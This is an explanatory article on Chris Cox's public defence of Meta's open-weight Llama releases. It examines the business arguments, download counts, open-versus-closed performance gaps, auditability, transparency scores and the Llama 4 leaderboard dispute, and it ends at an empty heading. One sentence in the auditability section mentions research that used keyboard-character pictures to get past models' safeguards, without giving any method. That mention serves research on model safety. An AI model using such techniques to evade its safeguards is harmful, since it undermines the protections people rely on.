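# Chris Cox's public defense of releasing Llama models with open weights

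## What part did Chris Cox play in Llama, and what are open weights?

Chris Cox is the chief product officer of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Until mid-2025 he also oversaw Meta's generative AI group, which built Llama, a family of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text). Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their leading models on their own machines. Critics warned that criminals and hostile states would also download the models. Cox was one of several Meta executives who publicly defended the policy, though he did so less often than some of his colleagues.

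### Open weights and closed models

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed. To answer a question, a computer turns it into numbers and runs them through a long calculation with the weights. The code for that calculation is short and fairly standard, so most of what the developer paid for is in the weights. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025, has 400 billion weights, according to The Next Platform's *With Its Llama API Service, Meta Platforms Finally Becomes A Cloud* (2025).

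A model has open weights when its developer publishes this file for download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file private, and customers receive only the model's answers, either in an app or by having their software send requests through a paid interface called an API.

People who download the weights can run the model privately. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, gave the example of a health care company that wants to manage its own data to comply with HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. A customer of a closed model usually has to send the data to someone else's servers and rely on a contract. Private use does take hardware, though. Meta designed Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, to fit on a single Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, while Maverick needs a board with eight of them.

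They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further to suit a task or change how it behaves. In another of Goldman's examples, a law firm could train a specialized legal model and own the result. Some sellers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what training to accept and keep the altered weights. No seller has that control over a downloaded model. By April 2025, developers had made tens of thousands of derivative models from Llama, according to a count by Cox reported by AEI, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra is one of them.

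People who download a model can keep using it as long as they have a computer that can run it, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. Meta learned this by accident with the first Llama, which it offered only to researchers who applied for access. The full model leaked within weeks and spread across the message board 4chan and various AI communities. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the effort to keep the model in "felt a bit like Swiss cheese."

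A company that releases a model's weights can also offer the model through an API. In April 2025 Meta began offering Llama through its own API, and Cox told developers they could start using it "with one line of code," as the South China Morning Post (2025) reported. Developers could then use Llama through Meta's API or download models from the same family.

### The releases

Meta's main Llama releases were these:

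- February 2023: Llama, for approved researchers, with no commercial license.
- July 2023: Llama 2, free for research and for most commercial use.
- April 2024: Llama 3.
- July 2024: Llama 3.1. On several benchmarks its largest version matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.
- April 2025: Llama 4, as Scout and Maverick. Meta repeatedly delayed a much larger third model, Behemoth.

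### Why the "open source" label is in dispute

Cox and Meta usually called Llama open source. In software, the term means code that anyone may use, study, change and share. The Open Source Initiative updated its definition of the term in late 2024 to cover AI models. Fortune (2024) noted that Llama does not meet that definition, even though the public can download and customize the models.

The license is one obstacle to calling Llama open source. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, found a clause in the Llama 2 terms that required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate license. The count applied to the calendar month before release, so the clause covered companies that were already above the threshold in June 2023 but not those that passed it later. Snapchat had reached 750 million users that year.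 An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Robison that the clause looked like a way to stop large competitors from profiting from Meta's work. The terms also barred people from using the model to improve other large language models and listed other forbidden uses. Open-source purists object to any such limit, whatever its purpose, because the definition of open source depends on freedom of use.

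The other obstacle is that Meta did not disclose the training data. A person with the weights can run and alter Llama but cannot repeat its training.

In October 2024 the Initiative accused Meta of "confusing" users and "polluting" the vocabulary, and pointed out that Google and Microsoft had switched to the phrase "open weights." Clegg compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music, said that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would qualify, and told Goldman that nobody owned "these two English words." He may be right about the words, but his answer doesn't address the license limits or the missing data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher then at the AI company Hugging Face, gave a more useful description when Llama 2 came out. He said it was not fully open source but was far more open than other recent releases of comparable models.

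Cox does not seem to have cared much about the distinction. At an investor conference in March 2025, he said Meta had stood behind "open source or open weights" from the beginning, according to the transcript in *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference* (2025). The safest reading of "open source" in his remarks about Llama is "open weights."

### Cox's role at Meta

Cox joined Facebook in 2005 as its thirteenth software engineer, helped build the first News Feed, and became chief product officer in 2014, according to Meta's official biography, *Chris Cox*. He left in March 2019 and returned to the same job in June 2020.

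Cox had authority over Llama because the leaders of Meta's AI work reported to him. After the first Llama, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a team to put generative AI into the company's apps and chose Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive, to run it. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR, Meta's long-standing AI research laboratory, into the same part of the company as that team. According to Goldman, Al-Dahle reported to Cox in 2024, as did Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The evidence that Cox oversaw Llama 3 and Llama 4 is therefore strong, but the evidence that he oversaw Llama 2 is weaker. By March 2025 he was telling investors that building up the generative AI team took almost all of his time.

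Zuckerberg, not Cox, decided to publish the weights. In the summer of 2023, LeCun and Pineau pressed for a wide release of Llama 2, while other executives worried about how Meta would ever charge for a free product and about its legal position if somebody used the model for hacking. LeCun told Goldman that Zuckerberg heard the various camps and made the decision himself. Goldman's account of the debate describes no role for Cox, but he was evidently close to it. "I remember the conversations we had internally," he told developers two years later, before listing the objections. In his public remarks, Cox was a senior manager defending his employer's policy, and he ran the group that carried it out. He had inside knowledge and an obvious interest in making the policy look good.

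Cox stopped overseeing the group sometime between late May and the end of June 2025. He was still in charge on 27 May, when, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), he wrote a memo dividing the work between a team for AI products and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took over the Llama models. In a 30 June memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, Zuckerberg wrote that the company's foundations, product and FAIR teams would all join a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Zuckerberg did not mention Cox in the memo, and Meta appears never to have announced a date for the handover.

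CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (December 2025) gave the clearest confirmation, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter who said Cox no longer oversaw the generative AI unit. They connected the change with Llama 4, which developers had received poorly. Critics had also accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures for the model. Capital Brief reported that Meta later dissolved AGI Foundations and that the group's two leaders went to work under Wang.

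In December 2026, the biography of Cox on Meta's website still listed the Generative AI and AI Research organizations among his responsibilities. That is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's memo, or with Meta's page on its chief AI officer, *Alexandr Wang*, which lists Wang as the leader of the Superintelligence Labs. Most likely, nobody updated the biography. The rest of its list is not in dispute. Cox runs Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, along with the privacy organization. He also kept some contact with AI. After the reorganization, he and Wang presented Meta's plans for its next models at an internal question-and-answer session, according to ContentGrip's *Meta bets big on ‘Mango’ and ‘Avocado’ AI models*.

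### Where Cox spoke about Llama, and how good the record is

Five public appearances between 2023 and 2025 come into question, and only the last three yield much on open weights.

- 17 October 2023, WSJ Tech Live, a conference in Laguna Beach, California. Cox talked about the demand from businesses for better AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Says Advertisers Want Better AI Chatbots*. The newspaper's podcast on the talk, The Wall Street Journal's *Tech Live 2023* (2023), billed it as a discussion of chatbots as friends. Neither outlet reported a remark on openness, which does not exclude one in the question period.
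- April 2024, a Meta event in London shortly before Llama 3. Clegg and LeCun argued for openness, while Cox described plans to build the new model into Meta's products, DailyAI reported.
- 9 May 2024, Bloomberg Tech in San Francisco. Two Bloomberg journalists asked Cox about Llama and about its use in China.
- 5 March 2025, the Morgan Stanley conference. Cox explained to investors what Meta got out of giving the model away.
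- 29 April 2025, LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for Llama developers. Cox shared the keynote with two colleagues, Manohar Paluri and Angela Fan, according to Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025). This was his most direct reply to the people who had warned about misuse.

The wording of these statements may be unreliable. The Bloomberg interview survives as a video, Bloomberg Live's *Meta’s Cox on Building AI Into the Product Suite* (2024), and as a transcript on a website that collects interviews with executives. In the transcript, one of the journalists asks how many "computers or ankles" Meta used, apparently a transcription error. A more serious problem affects the passage where Cox came closest to conceding something to the critics. After discussing rising investment and models near the frontier, meaning the most capable ones of their time, he says in the transcript that "there are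 arguments there." A profile of Cox on the same web page quotes him as saying that "there just needs to be more scrutiny on open source," which is a much bigger concession and does not appear in the transcript. The video is the best source for checking what he said.

The Morgan Stanley transcript has similar errors. Llama appears as "LAMA" and Meta AI as "NetAI," and Cox is quoted as saying the hard problem with shopping suggestions would be "how to have it be annoying," where he must have meant the opposite. A lost word could also reverse the meaning of a remark about safety. NBC Washington carried a CNBC report of the interview that confirms what Cox said about Llama 4, and Meta (2025) promised investors an audio replay.

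The best text source on LlamaCon is The Next Platform, a trade publication that quoted Cox at length. Its article wrongly dates Llama 4's launch to the week of the conference, but its account of his remarks on derivative models agrees with AEI's. Meta also posted the keynote online at its *LlamaCon letters*, where readers can check the quotations.

Cox's public record on open weights is thin compared with his colleagues'. Zuckerberg praised open source when he announced Llama 2 and published a long essay about it, "Open Source Is the Path Forward," in July 2024. Clegg argued for the policy in the *Financial Times* as well as in London, and LeCun had wanted Facebook's AI research to be open since before he joined the company in 2013. The coverage cited here quotes no X post by Cox about open weights and no public defense of them by him after LlamaCon. By June 2026 Meta was moving away from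 the open approach and working on a proprietary model, according to The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months*. No public comment by Cox on that change has been found.

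## Why did Cox say open release was good for developers and for Meta?

At LlamaCon on 29 April 2025, Cox recalled that some colleagues had thought the people who wanted to release Llama were "nuts." They asked whether it made sense to spend so much on training a model and then give it away. They also worried that outside developers would distract Meta from its own products, and that an open model might never come close to the best closed ones. In the passages The Next Platform quoted, Cox addressed the doubt about performance but not the one about money. In two earlier interviews, he had given most of his reasons for thinking that release was worthwhile. Zuckerberg explained the business logic most plainly.

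### The comparison with free software

Cox compared open AI to open-source software at all three events. He told Bloomberg Live on 9 May 2024 that when he joined Facebook in 2005, its engineers were building on four open-source programs: the Linux operating system, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the PHP programming language. He said Facebook could not afford commercial software and that much of Silicon Valley started the same way. He listed the same four programs for investors on 5 March 2025, and at LlamaCon he said open AI could be safer and more secure "just like Linux."

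In 2005, though, Facebook was a start-up using software that other people had written, much like a start-up that downloaded Llama in 2024. Facebook's history is good evidence that free tools help young companies, but weaker evidence that giving tools away helps the giver, which was Meta's role with Llama. Zuckerberg gave a better example of that benefit in his July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-center designs, because suppliers then standardized on them.

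Linux and Llama also differ in how their errors can be fixed. If a Linux program crashes on certain files, a programmer can read the code, find the faulty line and send in a correction. The maintainers check it, and everyone gets it in the next version. If Llama gives the wrong dose for a drug, there is no line about the drug in the file of weights. The error comes from many numbers acting together, and researchers usually can't trace it to a few of them and correct those without side effects.

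An outsider can fine-tune the model on the correct doses. That may fix the answers, but it can also disrupt other behavior, and it produces a separate model that Meta can't easily incorporate into the next Llama. Developers sometimes average the weights of related models, but the results are uneven, and the method is far less reliable than adding two corrections to the same program. The most reliable fix is to retrain on better data, but outsiders don't have Meta's data, and most don't have the money.

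Outsiders can fix the ordinary software around the model, such as the programs that load the weights and run the calculation. In *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon*, Winkler named llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang as freely available tools that could already host Llama models. Programmers can read and correct that code just as they do with Linux, so Cox's comparison works well for these tools, though it works poorly for the weights.

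### Developers, and people who could not pay

Llama 3 was about three weeks old when Cox spoke in May 2024, and he said he had spent much of that time listening to people who built tools on it. Some were making toolkits for fields such as law, banking and medicine. Others were making the model cheaper to run through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Cox wondered whether a version could run on a watch or a pair of glasses.

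In March 2025 Cox also cited distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Zuckerberg had already made both points in his essay, calling the largest Llama 3.1 model the best choice for distilling smaller ones and estimating that developers could run it on their own machines for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Developers did build on Llama. At LlamaCon, Cox counted tens of thousands of derivative models. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, outperformed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at half its size, according to AEI's *Agents, Access, and Advantage* (2025). In March, Cox had also named Zoom, Shopify, Spotify and the Mayo Clinic as users. The total is less impressive than these examples because it counts an abandoned experiment the same as Nemotron.

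Cox supported his argument about access with one example. He told Bloomberg that Meta had worked with an open-source medical database on a tool that gave doctors advice and support in local languages. He did not name the tool or the countries in the transcript. "You don't get that if you're charging for a model," he said. That goes too far, since a closed lab can give a clinic free access. But the clinic would then depend on the lab's continued goodwill and an internet connection, which it wouldn't need with a downloaded model.

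Better-documented cases came later. Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025) listed ten winners of grants worth more than $1.5 million in total. They included Solo Tech, which offers offline AI support in rural parts of the United States, and FoondaMate, a multilingual study tool for students in Africa and elsewhere. Meta chose and paid these groups, so their projects show what people can build with Llama, but not how often people build such things unprompted. At LlamaCon, the chief executive of the data company Databricks also described how Crisis Text Line used a customized Llama to identify people at risk of suicide.

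Meta itself also limited access. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, meaning it handles images as well as text, and Winkler pointed out that the license barred the use of multimodal models in the European Union.

In the Bloomberg interview, Cox said he was not "a complete zealot about open source," and he called for a disciplined historical study of how open source had benefited different communities.

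### Researchers and outside improvements

At the Morgan Stanley conference, the interviewer asked Cox what Meta gained from offering leading open models. Cox recounted the history of Linux and PHP, then talked about recruitment. He said that many of the best researchers and engineers want to work in the open for reasons of safety, geopolitics and auditability, and that they are "the type of people who built the company." Zuckerberg did not use this argument in his essay, so it is the part of the business case that is most clearly Cox's own.

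The claim that openness attracts talent did not hold up well over the following months. Citing a *New York Times* report, Crouse (2025) recounted in *Meta's Tumultuous AI Era May Leave Llama Behind* that by late June 2025 Meta was offering researchers nine-figure pay packages, and that four people from OpenAI, a mostly closed lab, had accepted. CNBC reported that some of Meta's expensive recruits and the leaders of its new AI organization had questioned the open approach and preferred to build a more powerful proprietary model. Openness may well have drawn people to Meta in earlier years, but by then Zuckerberg evidently thought he needed a different team and a great deal of money to hire it.

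Cox also told investors that Meta benefited from work done outside the company, "all the way down to the level of like silicon optimization." This is plausible because a chipmaker that wants Llama's users as customers will tune its chips and software for Llama, and Meta then pays less for each answer the models generate in its own apps. Zuckerberg made the same argument in 2024 and added that these tools would never develop if Meta were the only user of Llama.

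Meta has no guarantee of getting the improvements back, however. Linux's license requires anyone who distributes an altered version to publish the altered code, but Llama's terms did not require developers to publish models they built from it. Rivals can also learn from what Meta releases. According to CNBC's sources, some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek had used pieces of Llama's architecture in R1.

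### Why a free model cost Meta less

The competitive argument is Zuckerberg's. He said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models. If either published its best weights, any company with enough chips could offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it, and the lab would have to cut its price. Meta, however, got more than 97 percent of its 2025 revenue from advertising, according to The Next Platform, and advertisers on Instagram do not care whether others can download Llama.

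Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor. He complained that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build on the iPhone. He feared the same from a closed AI company, and hoped that a widely used open model would prevent it. He didn't think releasing Llama would give away much of an advantage, because he expected so much competition that any one model would be only slightly ahead of the next best.

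Cox's public remarks fit this logic, but the coverage does not show him making the argument. He did support part of it when he told investors that the teams behind advertising and video recommendations were also waiting for chips. Meta planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure. It would have bought much of the hardware without Llama, and it needed a language model for its own apps anyway, so publishing the weights added little to its spending.

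Cox spent much of the rest of his answer on the four million advertisers who used Meta's AI tools to make images and text, and on businesses that might let Llama answer customers on WhatsApp. Neither was a reason for open release, because Meta could have offered both with a closed model.

Zuckerberg's argument explains why giving Llama away cost Meta little, but it depends on Meta not selling access, and Meta complicated that by launching the Llama API at LlamaCon. Four months earlier, in December 2024, Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president who shared the LlamaCon keynote with Cox, had called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world that would "enclose AI and have an API for intelligence," according to Fortune.

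The API was more open than most because customers could fine-tune a small Llama model on Meta's machines and then take the new weights elsewhere. Winkler found this "extremely practical," though other services already offered something similar. Meta described the launch as a limited free preview, while The Next Platform treated it as a pay-per-use service and a future source of revenue. If Meta did charge, customers could take the same weights to another host, so Meta would start to lose sales because of open release.

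### What the download figures count

Cox told investors on 5 March 2025 that Llama had passed 800 million downloads, "which means a million a day." That average is right, since the first Llama had been released roughly 740 days earlier. Meta announced a billion downloads on 18 March, an average of some 1.3 million a day over about 750 days. By LlamaCon the total was 1.2 billion.

Cox's figure of 800 million was probably an old count. To get from there to a billion in thirteen days, Llama would have needed about 15 million downloads a day, but the rate over the next six weeks was under 5 million. AEI reported a total of 650 million for December 2024, and steady growth from then to the March announcement would have passed 800 million around the end of January.

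Cox warned that downloading Llama was not like downloading a consumer app. A company may download the same file every time it starts another server, and automated tests may download it many times a day. One person may try four versions and keep none. But Spotify could download a model once and use it to serve millions of listeners. The download count therefore can't be converted into a number of users. It is an even worse measure of value, because a download that saves a hospital money counts the same as one that somebody soon deletes.

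According to The Next Platform, Cox said that people downloaded derivative models hundreds of thousands of times a month. Llama as a whole had averaged about 45 million downloads a month. If both numbers are right, derivatives made up at most 2 percent of downloads, and the rest were Meta's own versions.

### Llama 4 and the turn to closed models

In March 2025 Cox told investors that Llama 4 would match the intelligence of the large Llama 3 models with much smaller ones. He also described reasoning, which means working through a problem in steps before answering, as part of "what's expected in a new model today." Meta released Llama 4 a month later without a reasoning model. Winkler noted that Cox said little at LlamaCon about reasoning or small models because Meta had none to offer, while the Chinese company Alibaba had presented both in its Qwen3 family the day before the event. Maverick,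 a Llama 4 model, ranked 38th on LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, and DeepSeek's model ranked seventh. Meta's own entry on the leaderboard was in dispute. Winkler concluded that Meta, once the leader in open models, had become one of many followers.

That hurt the business case. Developers build tools for the models they want to use, so Meta gets fewer improvements back from a weak model, even if it is freely available.

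In late June the *New York Times* reported that Zuckerberg, Cox and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had privately discussed replacing Llama with models from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Crouse's summary, they had made no final decision, and a spokesperson said Meta remained "fully committed to developing Llama." Crouse's summary does not include Cox's position. Executives with a struggling product should consider alternatives, but a year earlier Zuckerberg had defended Llama as a way to avoid relying on a competitor's closed model. Meta later relied on outside models from Black Forest Labs and Midjourney for Vibes, its feed of AI-generated videos, CNBC reported.

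Zuckerberg also became more guarded about releasing weights, partly for safety reasons. He gave Llama a whole section of his remarks on the January 2025 earnings call but mentioned it just once in October. Meta then built a new family of models, Muse, and at first kept its main model, Muse Spark, closed.

### The return to open weights in 2026

Meta changed direction again on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer and was distilled from the closed Muse Spark. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) described its license as "permissive". In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, and suggested that the company might be trying to regain momentum after falling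 short of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The model's name left some doubt about its version, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identified it as 1.2. The open version had extra safety training.

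By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. In September, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would release the newer Muse Spark 1.3 openly. Three days before the October release, Meta had introduced two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. With Llama, Meta had published the best models it had ready, but now it was selling its best models and giving away an older one.

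The license fits that change. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, read it as requiring a separate agreement from any company that deploys the model in its products and earns more than $20 million a month. Other developers of open models use such clauses to get a share of the revenue when hosting companies resell their models. Such a requirement is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 statement that selling access was not Meta's business. No comment by Cox on either Muse release has been found.

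### How far open models trail closed ones

At LlamaCon, Cox said open models could be "performant at the frontier." Llama 2 had been far behind it. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models on a composite of four tests, with the best model of the period set at 100. The largest Llama 2 scored 39.9, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. A year later, the largest Llama 3.1 scored 86.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trailed closed ones. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index of AI capability. The largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

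The lag grows each day until a better open model appears. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Closed labs may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the real lag longer. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

For many buyers, a few months matter less than the price. Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Opus scored higher on one widely used index at the time.

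Cox was right about the performance of open models in general, but Llama did not become the most advanced model in the industry from 2025, as Zuckerberg had expected. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models that would have been ahead of every Western one in October 2026 if Meta and the American start-up Reflection had not released new models. He also found that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, so Meta may still win some developers back. But they no longer need Meta for a strong open model, and when they choose Kimi, much of the outside work that Cox hoped would come back to Meta goes to Moonshot.

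## Do open weights let outsiders check a model, as Cox argued?

In March 2025, Cox told investors that "auditability" was one reason talented people believe in open work, according to *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference*. He did not explain who would audit a model or how, and no other public remark by him on auditing has been found.

### Meta's fuller argument

When it released Llama 2, Meta (2023) said its open approach "promotes transparency and access." It explained why in a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was collecting views on open weights. Meta argued that regulators, experts and hobbyists who can examine a model will quickly find faults that a company's own staff might miss. It had tracked dozens of bug reports and requests from Llama 2 developers, and said these had led to changes in its next models and safety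 tools. It added that if someone steals a closed model, only the developer knows enough about it to limit the harm.

Meta's examples from software are weaker evidence than it suggested. It credited the open-source community with finding and fixing the security flaws Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. But Heartbleed had been in public code for about two years before anyone reported it, and Shellshock for about 25. Spectre and Meltdown were processor flaws that outside researchers found even though the designs were secret.

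Meta also wrote that closed models "must rely on in-house experts" for this work, which is too strong. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual study of what AI companies disclose, found that some companies let outside evaluators test their models before release. OpenAI also runs a program for reporting flaws in its models.

Meta's examples from AI research are mixed. One is a study of using pictures made of keyboard characters to get past a model's safeguards. Meta says the research covered closed models as well as Llama 2, so it did not depend on having the weights. A better example is the University of Maryland's work on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-written. The researchers used OPT, a language model Meta released in 2022. Their method makes the model slightly favor certain words at each step,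 which takes more control than a paid interface normally gives.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

People with the weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model. Suppose a researcher reports that a model gives worse loan advice to people with foreign names. Another researcher can download the same file, ask the same questions with the same settings, and see whether the result is the same. With a paid interface, the company may have updated the model between tests, added a filter or changed the hidden instructions sent with each question. If the second result is different, the researchers can't easily tell whether the first was wrong or the model has changed. Many companies offer dated versions of their models to reduce this problem, but eventually retire them.

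Researchers can also look inside the model and record the long lists of numbers it produces at each stage of processing a sentence. They can search these for a pattern that appears, for instance, whenever the sentence is false, then change the pattern and run the calculation again. If the answer changes in the expected way, the pattern probably helps cause the answer and doesn't just accompany it. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely words.

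The third kind of test measures how fine-tuning changes a model. A hospital could test Llama on medical questions and on how often it gives dangerous advice, train it on the hospital's own records, and then repeat both tests. A customer who buys fine-tuning from a closed developer can't inspect the altered weights or check what else the company's system does to the answers.

In the May 2025 paper *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used the open weights of Llama and other models to measure how much of certain books the models had memorized. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

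A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could look up the probability of each correct token and multiply the 50 numbers together instead of generating thousands of answers to find a match. The test is demanding because, to have an even chance of reproducing the passage, the model must give each correct token a probability of nearly 99 percent on average.

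The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had at least an even chance of reproducing passages that made up 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. For a similarly large version of the first Llama, the figure was 4.4 percent. The figures for most other books were much lower than Llama 3.1's result for Harry Potter. Measuring this required the probability of a particular continuation, even when it was very low, which paid interfaces generally do not provide.

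This is a real audit, and Meta could not have welcomed the result. Authors were already suing AI companies for using their books, and open weights let them collect evidence that a closed developer can withhold.

### What outsiders cannot learn from the weights

Cooper's team could test for Harry Potter because they had the book. They could not use the weights to list everything Meta had trained on. They also could not tell what Meta had removed from its data, or which internal tests it had run and decided not to publish.

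Meta disclosed some of this for Llama 4. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, collects and scores the company's disclosures. Meta said it trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion. The data included public and licensed material, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people's conversations with Meta AI. But Meta did not name the public datasets or the companies that licensed material to it, describe its filtering, or say how much of the text was in each language. Meta earned five of the 20 points for training data.

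Some of the gaps make Meta's test results harder to interpret. Meta published Llama 4's scores on many standard tests but not the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce them. Anyone can download the model and run the same tests, but a small change in the wording of a question can change the score. Meta also did not report how many of the test questions were in the training data. A model that has seen a question may have memorized the answer, in which case a high score is weak evidence that it can solve new problems. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied disclosed this overlap adequately.

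Cox had acknowledged the general problem in May 2024, when a journalist asked whether regulators were right to look into companies that train models on their users' posts. He told Bloomberg Live that people needed transparency about the data and control over its use. He said there was "not a lot of transparency" and called it "an area we all need to improve." He added that Meta had been publishing its position and that it respected robots.txt, a file in which a website can ask automated programs to stay away.

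The weights are little help in checking that last claim. A website owner can check the site's logs for visits from Meta's crawler, the program that collects pages, but cannot tell whether Meta got the same text elsewhere. Meta states in its documentation that two of its other programs may ignore robots.txt, one when a user requests a page and the other during security checks. This is compatible with what Cox said as long as Meta does not train on those pages, but outsiders cannot verify that it doesn't.

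In the same interview, Cox said that much of the hard work in building a model went into cleaning, understanding and measuring the data. Meta may have kept the data secret because competitors would like to know how it did this work. In its NTIA submission, Meta said it didn't publish training data for privacy reasons, and it opposed any rule requiring it to give outsiders access. Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's posts in bulk, but it doesn't explain why Meta couldn't describe its filters. IBM, which also publishes weights, gave enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct its training data and allowed outside parties such as auditors to see it.

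### Meta's falling transparency score

For the Stanford index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Meta came first in the first edition, in October 2023, with 54 points for Llama 2, according to the chart in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Its score rose to 60 in May 2024, the month of Cox's remark about transparency, then fell to 31 in the most recent edition, from December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average company scores in those three editions were 37, 58 and 41.

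The last two scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers replaced the list of questions for 2025 and made some of them harder. But the other companies faced the same change, and most lost far fewer points than Meta. Amazon lost 2, Google 6 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and the AI company Writer improved. So the new questions probably explain only part of Meta's fall. Meta also published less than before, with no technical report for Llama 4. Among the six companies in all three editions, it fell from first to last, below OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed.

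Publishing weights earns only one point directly, and in some places the scoring gives too little credit for what outsiders can learn from the weights. For example, companies are scored on whether they disclose how much time and computing power their model needs for a specified task. Meta got no point for replying that anybody could measure this because the weights were available. That is fair for an index of what companies disclose, but a researcher who wants this information is better off with Llama than with a closed model that has the same score.

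In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies with open models had a higher average transparency score than the eight with closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. They averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. Meta's score applies to Llama 4, not to its later Muse models.

European law also treats weights and documentation separately. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin pointed out that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models.

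### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

In April 2025, outsiders found a discrepancy in Meta's claims about Llama 4. The LM Arena leaderboard turns people's votes into a chess-style rating. Meta announced a rating of 1417 for Maverick. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that this put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Testers then noticed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta had attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Those words were easy to miss in a paragraph praising the model Meta was releasing.

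LM Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the questions, both answers and the votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LM Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LM Arena also changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 11 April that version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said the experimental version was one of several it had tried and was optimized for conversation.

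The published weights helped with the last step. LM Arena could run the released Maverick without relying on Meta to supply the right version, and anyone else could compare its answers with the published ones. But the testers discovered the problem from the wording of the announcement and differences in the answers, not by inspecting weights. They could have done much the same with a closed model available through a paid interface. They also had no weights for the experimental version, so they couldn't examine how Meta had tuned it. No public comment by Cox on the dispute has been found.

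### Finding a fault does not fix the copies

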